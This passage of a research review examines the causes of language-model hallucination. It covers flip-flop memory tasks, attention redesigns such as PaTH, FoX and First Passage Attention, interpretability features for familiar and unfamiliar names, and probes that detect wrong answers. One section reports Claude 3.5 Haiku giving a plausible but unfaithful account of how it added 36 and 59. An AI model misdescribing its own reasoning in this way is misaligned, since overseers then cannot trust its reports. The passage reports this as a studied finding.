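The proofs rely on the size of attention scores, the number of layers, the bits that pass through a layer, or how often facts appear in training, not on opacity. If researchers could label every head and feature in a Transformer, none of these would change, so the same limits would apply.

Kalai and colleagues describe a model that is easy to inspect but cannot avoid some errors. A trigram model, a common design in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it, using what is essentially a table of word counts that anyone can read. It must make the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the two sentences are equally common and the correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind", the model is wrong at least half the time.

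Changes that remove errors can also make a model harder to inspect. A second attention layer removes the limit on finding grandfathers, but it adds heads whose inputs already mix information from several positions. The bracket model with uniform attention counts against the idea that diluted attention causes both opacity and errors, because its attention is fully diluted and unreadable, yet it makes no mistakes.

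The proofs set minimum error rates, so opacity could still add errors above the minimum.

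## Training networks on a one-bit memory task

In 2023, Liu and colleagues trained thousands of Transformers to remember a single bit and compared them with a small recurrent network. They measured how often training produces a network that makes a given error, which can't be learned from a proof that the error is possible. They knew of no earlier work that attributed hallucinations to a systematic flaw in the Transformer's architecture.

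### Write, ignore, read

The task, flip-flop language modelling, is named after the electronic circuit that stores one bit. A flip-flop string alternates between instructions and bits. The instruction w (write) stores the bit that follows it, and i (ignore) leaves the stored bit unchanged, whatever bit follows. The bit after r (read) must be the stored one. Every string starts with a write and ends with a read, and the model must predict the bit after each read.

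In the string "w 1 i 0 r 1 w 0 i 1 i 1 r", the missing last bit is 0:

| Instruction | Bit after it | Stored bit |
|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | 1 |
| i | 0 | 1 |
| r | 1 | 1 |
| w | 0 | 0 |
| i | 1 | 0 |
| i | 1 | 0 |
| r | ? | 0 |

The two most recent bits are both 1, so a model that copies the last bit it saw gets this wrong.

Many larger tasks, such as carrying a digit in long addition or following the value of a variable in a program, contain this one. The task should also suit attention, which can select one item and copy it. Liu and colleagues proved that a Transformer with two layers and one head per layer can do the task. The first layer marks the bits that follow a write, and the second attends to the latest marked bit. So if a larger Transformer fails, it can represent a solution but did not learn one.

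The strings in the main experiments had 512 symbols, or 256 instructions with their bits. In the training strings, each instruction had an 80% chance of being an ignore, a 10% chance of being a write and a 10% chance of being a read. Two further test sets used different proportions.

| Test set | Chance of an ignore | Strings | Reads tested | Writes per string, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like training | 80% | 1,000 | 26,508 | 26.4 |
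| Sparse | 98% | 100,000 | 353,875 | 3.5 |
| Dense | 10% | 3,000 | 345,781 | 115.3 |

Every string in the sparse and dense sets could have occurred in training, but many would have been extremely rare. The chance that the next 100 instructions are all ignores is about 2 in 10 billion in the training strings but 13% in the sparse ones. The sparse set therefore tests memory over long distances, and the dense set tests whether a model can pick out the latest of many writes.

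Any model with less than 100% accuracy counted as faulty. This is a strict standard, but a larger computation may use such a memory many times. If a model misreads one bit in a thousand, a calculation that needs a thousand reads goes wrong 63% of the time.

### Sporadic errors in Transformers

The baseline Transformer had six layers, eight heads per layer and 19 million parameters. Liu and colleagues trained 500 copies of it with different random seeds, each on 160,000 strings. Apart from a few runs that had not finished learning, the Transformers made no errors on strings like those in training. They made occasional errors on the sparse and dense sets, at many distances from the bit they needed.

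The number of errors varied widely from copy to copy. It also rose and fell within a single training run, while the score on ordinary strings stayed perfect. A developer who tested only on strings like the training data would have missed these errors.

The recurrent network was a one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters, less than 1% of the Transformer's size. It trained on a twentieth as many strings and reached 100% accuracy in all 100 runs. Larger LSTMs did equally well in smaller experiments.

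The Transformer's size did not explain the difference, since across 64 combinations of depth, vector length and number of heads, no measure of size consistently predicted how many errors a model made on the sparse and dense sets. The models also had not simply learned to look at the last few symbols. A model that did so would be close to guessing on the sparse set, where the Transformers were mostly right, and would do well on the dense set, where the needed bit is usually close by.

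### How attention picks the wrong symbol

Liu and colleagues propose two mechanisms for these attention glitches. One is dilution, which Hahn's theorem describes. Softmax attention spreads more thinly as a text gets longer. This can be harmless if the value vectors of ignored bits add nothing to the output, because then only the writes affect the output and the network can rescale it. Dilution is therefore a more plausible cause of the errors on dense strings, where a hundred or more writes share the attention.

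The other mechanism can mislead a head even if it attends to only one position. All the writes in a string match the query equally well, so the head has to use their positions to find the latest. The researchers analysed a single head whose position signal grows steadily along the string. In simplified form, when position i attends to position j, the score is

score = (m + n × i, if j is a write) + (a + c × i) × j,

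where m, n, a and c are numbers that the head learns. The first part favours writes, and the second favours later positions.

If c is positive, the preference for later positions grows with the length of the string, until a recent ignore outranks the write. If c is negative, the preference eventually reverses, and an old write outranks a newer one. The head can work at every length only if c is exactly zero, and training on short strings does little to push c to zero.

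Suppose m = 20, n = 0.1, a = 0.01 and c = 0.001, and a string starts with one write, followed only by ignores.

| Length of the string | Score of the write | Score of the last symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.1 | 11.0 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 255.0 |

The head puts nearly all its attention on the write at length 100, but at length 500 nearly all of it goes to a symbol that stores nothing.

A trained one-layer model drifted in much the same way. The researchers trained it on strings of length 500, then gave it one of length 834 with two writes. Early positions attended to the latest write, but the last positions attended almost entirely to recent symbols that held no information. However, the researchers tested the six-layer models at the same length as in training, so it is unclear how much this mechanism contributed to their errors.

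### What reduced the errors

In search of a remedy, Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 Transformers in all.

| Change | Effect on errors |
|---|---|
| Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data | By far the largest reduction; no errors found in 6 of 25 runs |
| More training on ordinary strings | Fewer on sparse strings, more on dense ones |
| Strong dropout (randomly blanking half of each input vector) | About 100 times fewer on sparse strings |
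| Fixed instead of learned position encodings | Fewer on dense strings, no clear benefit on sparse ones |
| Attention sharpening | About 10 times fewer |

Adding the rare strings to the training data helps because they are then no longer rare, but 19 of the 25 runs still made at least one error. The LSTM did not need these strings. Without them, no change to the transformer's architecture or training procedure removed all the errors.

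Attention sharpening penalizes a head during training for spreading its attention. One version of the penalty uses entropy, the sum of −α ln α over a head's attention weights α. For the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 from "Mary hurt herself", the entropy is 0.83. For 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 it is 0.23, and if one position has all the weight it is 0. The penalty pushes each head towards attending to a single position.

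The researchers did not test whether writing out intermediate steps would help. They expect that it often would, but that glitches could still occur within a single step.

### Clear patterns, wrong symbol

Sharpening also made the attention patterns easier to read. In one sharpened six-layer model, a head in the first layer attended only to the latest write, as a person would design it. Without sharpening, the patterns were more complicated, and sometimes a wrong symbol had the largest weight even though the output was correct. In those cases, multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, ranked the right symbol first.

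But some sharpened heads concentrated their attention on the wrong position. One attended to the first write in the string although a newer one had replaced it. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because early positions are visible from every later position, so the model is trained more on attending to them, but they don't have a full explanation. A one-layer model was much more likely to get stuck with this error when half of its training symbols were writes than when a tenth were.

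A clear attention pattern makes it easier to see which symbol a head retrieved, though the head may still have retrieved the wrong one. This helps with debugging because anyone who knows the task can spot the mistake at once. With diffuse attention, the same person might suspect a fault where there is none.

Sharpening improved both readability and accuracy, which fits the idea that diluted attention contributes to unreadable patterns and to errors. But the penalty directly changes how much irrelevant material a head mixes into its output, so this result does not show that unreadable patterns cause errors. Dropout and rare training strings reduced errors at least as much without aiming at readability. The LSTM made no errors, although it has no attention pattern to read and nobody needed to understand its 128-number state.

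### Attention that can discard old items

In ordinary attention, the score between two positions depends on their vectors and the distance between them, but not directly on the tokens in between. A new write therefore can't lower the score of an old one. Several newer designs change this, and the flip-flop task has become a common way to test them. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike et al., 2026) includes it among 16 small tasks for comparing 24 architectures.

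*PaTH Attention* (2025) lets every token between two positions alter the comparison. The score is

k_jᵀ H_(j+1) … H_i q_i, with H_t = I − β_t w_t w_tᵀ,

where k_j is the key, q_i is the query, I is the table that leaves a vector unchanged, and the model computes w_t (a vector of length 1) and β_t (a number between 0 and 2) from the text. If β_t is near 0, the token has almost no effect. If it is 1, the token removes the part of the key that points along w_t. Suppose that every write has the key (1, 0) and w = (1, 0). A new write with β = 1 then turns an old write's key into (0, 0), while ignores with β near 0 preserve it.

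The Forgetting Transformer, or FoX, uses a simpler mechanism, a forget gate. Each token has a gate between 0 and 1 that multiplies the attention weights on all earlier tokens before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. A write instruction with a gate near 0 almost erases the past. But an ignore instruction with a gate of 0.99 also erases a little, and 200 of them leave only 13% of the earlier weight.

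*PaTH Attention* compares these designs, along with stick-breaking attention, in models with one layer and two heads. Stick-breaking attention starts from the newest token and works backward, giving each token a share of the remaining weight. The table shows the percentage of reads each model got wrong.

| Type of attention | Sparse | Dense | Like training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaTH | 0.0001% | 0% | 0% |
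| FoX | 36.3% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Stick-breaking | 38.9% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, rotary positions | 40.3% | 0.01% | 6.9% |

Having only one layer severely restricts ordinary attention, which made errors even on strings like those in training. PaTH also computes w_t from three neighbouring tokens, so a single layer can take into account which instruction a bit follows. That may explain part of its lead.

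In October 2026, Liu (2026), in *First Passage Attention*, introduced a design that responds to the most disruptive event since an item appeared, not to the total of all events. (This is a different Liu from the lead author of the 2023 study.) Each head gives every position s a level ψ_s and every later position u a field value φ_u, and adds this bias to the attention score:

bias = β × min(0, lowest φ_u since s − ψ_s).

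An item keeps its full score until the field drops below the item's level. Suppose that every write has level 1, the field is 0 at writes and 2 everywhere else, and β = 10. The latest write then has a bias of 0, however many ignores follow it, and every earlier write has a bias of −10.

Liu trained each design from 15 random starting points on several published tasks. The table shows how many runs succeeded on three of those tasks. Selective Attention, another design in the comparison, lets later tokens mark earlier ones as obsolete.

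| Design | Flip-flop | Tracking variables | Looking up paired items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Stick-breaking | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| FoX | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Selective Attention | 15 | 2 | 12 |
| First Passage Attention | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| LSTM | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The flip-flop models had one layer, and a run counted as a success if its error rate was at most 1%, a much looser standard than zero errors. FoX succeeded in every run, although it got 8.3% of reads wrong on ordinary strings in the PaTH comparison. Here FoX also used rotary position encodings, and the strings were half as long as in the PaTH comparison, but neither difference has been shown to explain the discrepancy.

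Fixing one kind of retrieval can also break another. First Passage Attention failed every run of the lookup task because its first layer learned early in training to suppress attention from each value to its own key. Without the bias in the first layer, all 15 runs succeeded.

The bias gives observers a new way to see when a head stops using an item. In a language model with 110 million parameters, one head dropped the previous document when it reached the end-of-document marker. Another quickly dropped articles and punctuation but kept content words. Other heads were less clear. In 56 of the 144 heads, the field's underlying running total moved in opposite directions at opening and closing brackets, but its correlation with bracket depth was never above 0.25. Liu does not treat this as evidence that the model tracks brackets.

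### Recurrence or a preference for recent items?

The LSTM's gates do almost exactly what the flip-flop task requires, so its perfect score does not show that recurrence in general prevents these errors. The redesigned attention layers show that a network can solve the task without carrying a fixed-size state from word to word, although some of them use ideas from recurrent networks.

A preference for recent items is not enough either. *TRA* (Opper, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs in four-layer models. The table shows the percentage of strings each design got entirely right, averaged over four runs.

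| Design | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | 99.97 | 0.15 |
| Rotary positions | 72.8 | 100 |
| Differential attention | 77.8 | 100 |
| Forget gate | 93.4 | 100 |
| Threshold Relative Attention (TRA) | 100 | 100 |

Without position encodings, the models found a distant write among hundreds of ignores but could not tell which of many writes was the latest. With rotary encodings, they could identify the latest of many writes but had trouble finding a distant one among many ignores. Differential attention, which uses a second attention pattern to cancel out noise, did little better on sparse strings. A forget gate, which favours recent items, did better but still failed on some of them.

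TRA first discards every position that does not match the query, then favors the most recent of those that remain, counting only the remaining positions when it measures distance. If it discards 200 ignores, the write before them is the nearest item left. Opper and colleagues argue that ordinary attention handles relevance and position separately, so a strong preference for one can override the other. Their results suggest that the preference for the most recent relevant item is what helps, and that recurrence is one way to get it.

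Even that preference is wrong for some tasks. If someone types "c", "a", "t", presses backspace and types "r", the model should forget "t" but keep "c" and "a". A forget gate at the backspace weakens all three. In another test, *PaTH Attention* required models to recall an earlier value of a variable instead of the latest one. PaTH could recall values as far back as the third-last, while FoX and stick-breaking attention performed poorly.

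### Shortcuts in recurrent and hybrid models

Recurrent models can fail at a small extension of the same task. In *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, Zhou (2026) added an instruction that cancels the latest write and restores the previous bit. Zhou trained very small Mamba-2 models, with vectors of 16 numbers, on strings of up to 50 tokens.

On the standard task, the one-layer and two-layer models got 96% and 99% of strings of 51 to 100 tokens right. With the undo instruction, their accuracy fell to 79% and 87%. Zhou then tested the two-layer model on strings no longer than those in training, with 11 writes followed by 10 undos. The model got 41% right, which is worse than guessing.

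Zhou concludes that the model had learned to flip the current bit instead of retrieving the earlier one. Flipping gives the correct answer, 1, for "w 1 w 0 undo", but it gives 0 for "w 1 w 1 undo", where the answer is also 1. In 38% of the strings that the model got right, its answer depended on a write that an undo had already cancelled. But flipping alone can't explain a score below 50%, because ten flips restore the last bit written, which matches the first bit half the time in random strings.

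Whether Mamba-2 can represent the correct solution is also uncertain, because the relevant proof covers a related family of models. On a similar task, in which items are pushed onto a stack and removed again, First Passage Attention succeeded in 14 of 15 runs. One-layer versions of FoX, ordinary attention and Selective Attention succeeded in none. In that test, Liu trained the attention weights directly to focus on the right items, which is more help than a language model gets.

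Adding attention can even stop a recurrent network from generalizing to longer inputs. In *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids*, Phan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) trained models to add a list of numbers and give the last digit of the total. An LSTM trained on lists of up to 25 items was perfect on lists of 100. Five hybrids of LSTM and attention layers were nearly perfect up to 25 items, but at 30 their accuracy ranged from 11% to 73%. By 50 they were all at about 10%, no better than guessing.

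The LSTM inside each hybrid could have solved the task alone. Phan and colleagues attribute the failure to attention, which learned a shortcut that worked only at the training lengths. They then trained the LSTM with attention switched off and added attention later. This raised accuracy above 90% at three times the training length on a task that combined addition with looking up an item. The hybrid still needed attention, because on lookup alone with 50 items, the LSTM scored 53% and the Transformer 99%. The same architecture can therefore be reliable or unreliable depending on how its parts were trained.

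### From one bit to hallucination

Liu and colleagues offered the link between attention glitches and closed-domain hallucinations only as a hypothesis. It assumes that large language models contain parts that work like flip-flops. They considered it far beyond the scope of their work to test this, partly because the models' internals are opaque and researchers can't control the training data. They also said that false statements about the world may be unrelated to attention glitches.

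The researchers also gave language models a plain-English version of the task. Alice turned a light on or off, Bob ate a banana or an apple, and the model had to complete "The light is turned". They tested three sizes of GPT-2 and two larger models with 12 and 20 billion parameters. Larger models tended to do better, but all of them got worse as the text grew longer. The small Transformers made similar errors, but the cause could be different, since the language models also had to work out the task from an example. The test also didn't include a recurrent language model for comparison.

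If attention glitches matter in ordinary text, models with newer attention designs that avoid them on the flip-flop task should also be better at finding information in a document. *PaTH Attention* reports some indirect support for this from models with 760 million parameters trained on the same text. On BABILong, which asks questions about facts hidden in long passages from books, PaTH scored 24.6% and ordinary attention 13.8% at a length of 4,000 tokens.

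Liu's tests on language models show that success on the one-bit flip-flop task does not guarantee accurate retrieval from longer text. The models had to find a five-digit number in filler text up to twice as long as their training texts. First Passage Attention found it every time, FoX 73% of the time and ordinary attention never. Selective Attention found it only 11% of the time, although it had solved the flip-flop task in all 15 runs.

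Replacing the attention in a trained model has not consistently improved its scores either. Converting Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to PaTH lowered its score on one mathematics benchmark from 69.1 to 65.4 but raised it on another from 18.1 to 21.9. Its score on a set of long-text tasks fell slightly, from 94.4 to 93.2. The conversion itself may have damaged the model, so this is weak evidence against the hypothesis.

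Liu also designed a test in more natural text, with questions about Python code, hidden objects and revised documents. None of the four models could reliably answer the control questions, so the test was unusable. The retrieval benchmarks count wrong answers about a given text, but they don't show whether a head retrieved the wrong item or something else went wrong. To confirm the hypothesis, researchers would have to find the head that caused a particular hallucination, make it retrieve the right item and check whether the model still makes the false statement.

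## Internal signals that accompany confident errors

A language model's internals may differ when it states a falsehood rather than a fact. Some researchers look for the difference by changing features or attention heads and checking whether the model starts or stops giving false answers. Others train a detector to predict from the unmodified model's internals which answers are wrong. If such a detector works, the internals contained information about the error that the answer did not reflect, and illegible internals can't fully explain the error.

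### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They collected the names of thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and tested two of Google's Gemma 2 models on facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

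They then used sparse autoencoders to see which features were active on the last token of each name. Each feature got a score:

separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it.

A feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. To find features that work for every type of name, the researchers ranked them by their lowest score across the four types. They reversed the subtraction to rank features for known names. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on the known names "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the unknown names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

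Ferrando and colleagues next changed these features in the chat version of the model while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question, for all four types of name. Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. Refusals fell much further when the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the model could write in the unknown-name direction.

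On one prompt, the unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but strengthening the known-name feature made it invent an answer. On another, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player.

These interventions were large, adding a vector about twice as long as the running vector it changed. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Increasing the strength also did not always produce more cautious answers. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unaltered small model invented "Berlin, Germany". With the vector added at strengths of 200 to 400, the model answered that it had no information, but at 500, which was within the range used in the main experiment, it called him a professional soccer player.

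The features also affect attention. Some heads in later layers copy facts from the position of a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature lowered this attention even for known names, and strengthening the known-name feature raised it. In this case, the attention weight on a name partly reflects whether the model has facts to retrieve there.

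### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, and it continued with "Pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. When they asked about his sport as a user would in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

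In the attribution graph for the apology, features related to sport promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted an apology more strongly. This group receives input from features that are active in almost any chat, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names add to that input. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the group, and the model answered "Basketball".

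Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by strengthening the known-answer features in the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening the same features in the question about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Under this account, strengthening the unfamiliar-name features should have made the model decline the question about Jordan, but it did not. Most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity, which the researchers take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

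The same features help explain a hallucination that nobody induced. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It replied that it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

Several of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, but no known-answer features were active for Batson. Weakening these features enough made the model decline the question about Karpathy, and strengthening them in the question about Batson made it invent a paper. The model probably recognised a name and treated this as a sign that it had the answer. That mistake is easy to understand once the features have labels.

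The evidence comes from a handful of prompts, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as existence proofs. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The method has some independent support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replicated another of the cases, in which a model identifies Texas as the state containing Dallas before it names the capital, Austin. It found similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B using the model's ordinary neurons instead of learned features. This makes the general approach more credible, but the account of hallucination remains untested outside Gemma, Llama and Claude.

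### An inaccurate account of its own arithmetic

One might hope to avoid all this work by asking the model how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with the sum 36 + 59. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, and the attribution graph showed it working along two paths at once:

1. One path made a rough estimate. Features for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" activated a feature for sums near 92.
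2. The other found the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph for this longer exchange contained the same estimate and last-digit features as before.

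In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through a separate process that gave it no description of its own method. The model's explanation of an error could be wrong for the same reason.

The last-digit feature was also active in text that contained no written sum. The model used it to complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is the volume number plus 1959, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The mechanism therefore affects real outputs, and it suggests how a mistake could arise. If the rough estimate for 36 + 59 were 88 instead of 92, the two paths would combine to give 85, which is ten too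 low.

### Heads that repeat a false premise

Closed-domain hallucination is easier to study in vision-language models, which answer questions about images, because the correct answer is visible in the picture. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures whose objects the model had counted correctly when asked directly. The researchers then asked it to describe more objects than the picture showed, for example four waterlilies in a picture of three.

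The three models usually gave the true number when the picture had two to four objects, but with more than four, they accepted the false number in up to 80–90% of cases and often described the extra objects in detail. One described 59 cats in a picture of nine. Two of the models accepted the false number more often when they had been less sure of the true one (correlations of 0.37 and 0.46), but the correlation was weak in the third (0.10).

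To find the cause, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over many inputs, which removed information about the specific prompt. They ranked the heads by how often this replacement switched the answer from the false number to the true one, then disabled the top three in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in each of the other two models. The table shows percentages of all answers, including some that contained no number.

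| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| False number, unaltered model | 42.6 | 56.5 | 64.1 |
| False number, random heads disabled | 37.8 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| False number, selected heads disabled | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| True number, unaltered model | 45.7 | 37.7 | 30.5 |
| True number, selected heads disabled | 77.8 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

Disabling the same heads also reduced errors when the prompt gave the wrong colour for an object. Ordinary counting improved by 4 points in LLaVA-OneVision and changed by less than 1 point in the other models. Scores on two general tests of image understanding changed by less than 2 points. The heads do have some legitimate use, since Qwen2-VL's success rate at repeating a sentence on request fell from 100% to 96%.

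Many of the selected heads were in the first layer, and half of the top ten were the same in LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL. These two models handle images differently but share a language model, so the tendency to repeat the prompt probably comes from the language model.

Other heads work against a false premise. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, studied five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using questions that presuppose something the picture contradicts. They measured a model's preference for the false answer as

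L = log p(false answer) − log p(true answer).

They ran the model on the misleading question and on a neutral question about the same picture. Then they copied one head's output from the neutral run into the misleading run and recorded the drop in L as the head's score. For example, if the false answer starts with a probability of 0.6 and the true one with 0.2, L is 1.10. If copying the output changes both probabilities to 0.4, L falls to 0 and the head's score is 1.10. A positive score means that the head had been contributing to the hallucination, and a negative score that it had been counteracting it.

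All five models had heads of both kinds. On average, the driving heads' total score was about 1.5 times that of the resisting heads. Resistance was more concentrated. The top five resisting heads accounted for 27% of the resistance, while the top five driving heads accounted for 14% of the driving effect. Disabling the driving heads reduced hallucination, disabling the resisting heads increased it, and disabling the same number of random heads changed little. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the false premise before and after the researchers disabled the driving heads. They chose these heads using questions about absent objects, so the second benchmark tests whether the effect carries over to new data.

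| Model | Absent objects, before | After | Second benchmark, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28.8 | 22.5 | 64.0 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 30.5 | 25.9 | 44.6 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 44.4 | 22.4 | 94.8 | 76.1 |
| InternVL3 | 69.0 | 42.9 | 94.0 | 75.6 |
| LLaVA | 86.4 | 66.1 | 99.2 | 95.0 |

Every rate fell, but many errors remained, so the selected heads are only part of the cause. Jiang and colleagues also built a version that disables the driving heads only when the resisting heads' activity indicates a conflict between question and picture. This version reduced hallucination in all five models. Accuracy on neutral questions stayed within 2 points of the original in three models but fell by about 5 points in InternVL3 and 6 in LLaVA.

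These experiments come close to testing for a link between attention glitches and hallucination, but they revealed a different fault. The heads in the counting study accurately copied the number in the prompt, so they did not retrieve the wrong item. The models' mistake was to rely on that number when the picture showed a different one.

### Probes that predict wrong answers

Researchers can train a probe using only examples of right and wrong answers, but they need a suspected cause of the error, such as a head or a feature, before they can intervene. They usually score probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

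Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA, an early probe of this kind, in 2023. *CausalGaze* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four sets of questions, using three models with about 7 billion parameters each, and it scored between 0.77 and 0.83. Semantic entropy, a common alternative, measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when the same question is repeated several times. It scored between 0.59 and 0.73 in the same tests.

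Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that the signal available to a probe is strongest at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUROC for Mistral 7B Instruct on general-knowledge questions, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, and mathematics.

| Detector | General knowledge | Pronouns | Mathematics |
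|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the answer's own words | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Probe at the last word of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Lowest output score among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

But probes trained on one dataset often did poorly on another. Across ten datasets, most did better than chance on data from the other datasets, but they rarely beat a simple check of the model's output scores, which needs no access to the internals. Probes transferred better between tasks that call for the same skill, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness instead of a universal one.

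Those tests used questions with short, checkable answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers as the model writes them. For each token, the probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the running vector in a late layer, w and b are numbers the probe learns, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The score for a name or date is the highest score of any of its tokens, because in "born in 2002" only the final digits may be wrong.

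The researchers got training labels by having Claude 4 Sonnet check each name and date through web searches. These labels contain errors. They matched a human checker's labels in 84% of 50 cases. In a test with planted mistakes, the procedure found 81% of the mistakes but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. "Adapted" means the researchers also trained small additions to the model's layers. The last column shows the best of three measures of the model's uncertainty, including semantic entropy.

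| Test | Probe | Adapted probe | Best uncertainty measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Medical answers (not in training) | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Short general-knowledge questions | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics (not in training) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The plain probe is better evidence of what the original model contains, because the adapted version changes the model and might create some of the signal it detects. The plain probe did not always outperform the uncertainty measures. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, one measure scored higher on general knowledge (0.94 against 0.92) and another matched the probe on mathematics.

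The medical results look better than Orgad and colleagues' findings on transfer would suggest, but recalling medical names is much the same skill as recalling other names. The success in mathematics is harder to explain. Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe transferred from general knowledge to mathematics, and they could not explain why.

A probe with a high AUROC can still make many mistakes in use. On long answers, the best probes catch about 70% of invented items when set to wrongly flag 10% of true ones. In a text with 1,000 names and dates, 100 of them invented, such a probe would flag about 70 invented items and 90 true ones, so most of its warnings would be false alarms.

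### Detectors built on attention

Detectors can also use attention patterns as input. Lookback Lens, a 2024 method, calculates how each head divides its attention between the source text and the words the model has already written. If a head puts 0.3 of its attention on the source and 0.1 on the new words, its ratio is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. A simple classifier then uses the ratios from all the heads to predict whether a passage is faithful to the source. The method targets closed-domain hallucinations, for which neglect of the source is an obvious possible cause.

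More recent detectors treat the model's internals as a graph in which the tokens' vectors are the points and the attention weights are the links. HaluGNN feeds this graph to a second neural network that classifies the answer as true or false. CausalGaze, by Kong and colleagues, first adjusts the links according to their importance,

S = |A × ∂L/∂A|,

where A is an attention weight and L is the detector's training error. A link matters only if its weight is large and changing it would alter the detector's error. The table gives AUROC on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions.

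| Detector | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| SAPLMA (vectors only) | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| HaluGNN | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| CausalGaze | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Both graph methods beat the older probe, but they also use a more powerful classifier and add vectors to the attention data, so the comparison does not show how much the attention weights contributed. On Llama 2, adjusting the links improved the score by 0.0002, far less than the reported margin of error of 0.01.

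The method that Kong and colleagues call a causal intervention changes the graph that the detector receives, not the language model that wrote the answer. Its results therefore show which links help the detector, but not whether the language model would have answered differently with other attention weights, which is the question Jain and Wallace's critics and defenders debated.

### When the signal is there but the answer is wrong

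If a probe can detect that an answer is wrong, the model has in some sense failed to use information it had. Orgad and colleagues tested this by sampling 30 answers to each question from Mistral 7B Instruct and using the probe to pick one. This improved accuracy on all three tasks. The gain was small where the model was usually right, but reached 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer.

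Ferrando and colleagues found a similar mismatch. They asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song. The model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names, although its internal features separated known from unknown names well. Strengthening or weakening those features shifted the answer only slightly. In the vision-language models, the resisting heads' activity predicted a conflict between question and picture with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95, yet the models followed the false premise in 29 to 86% of cases.

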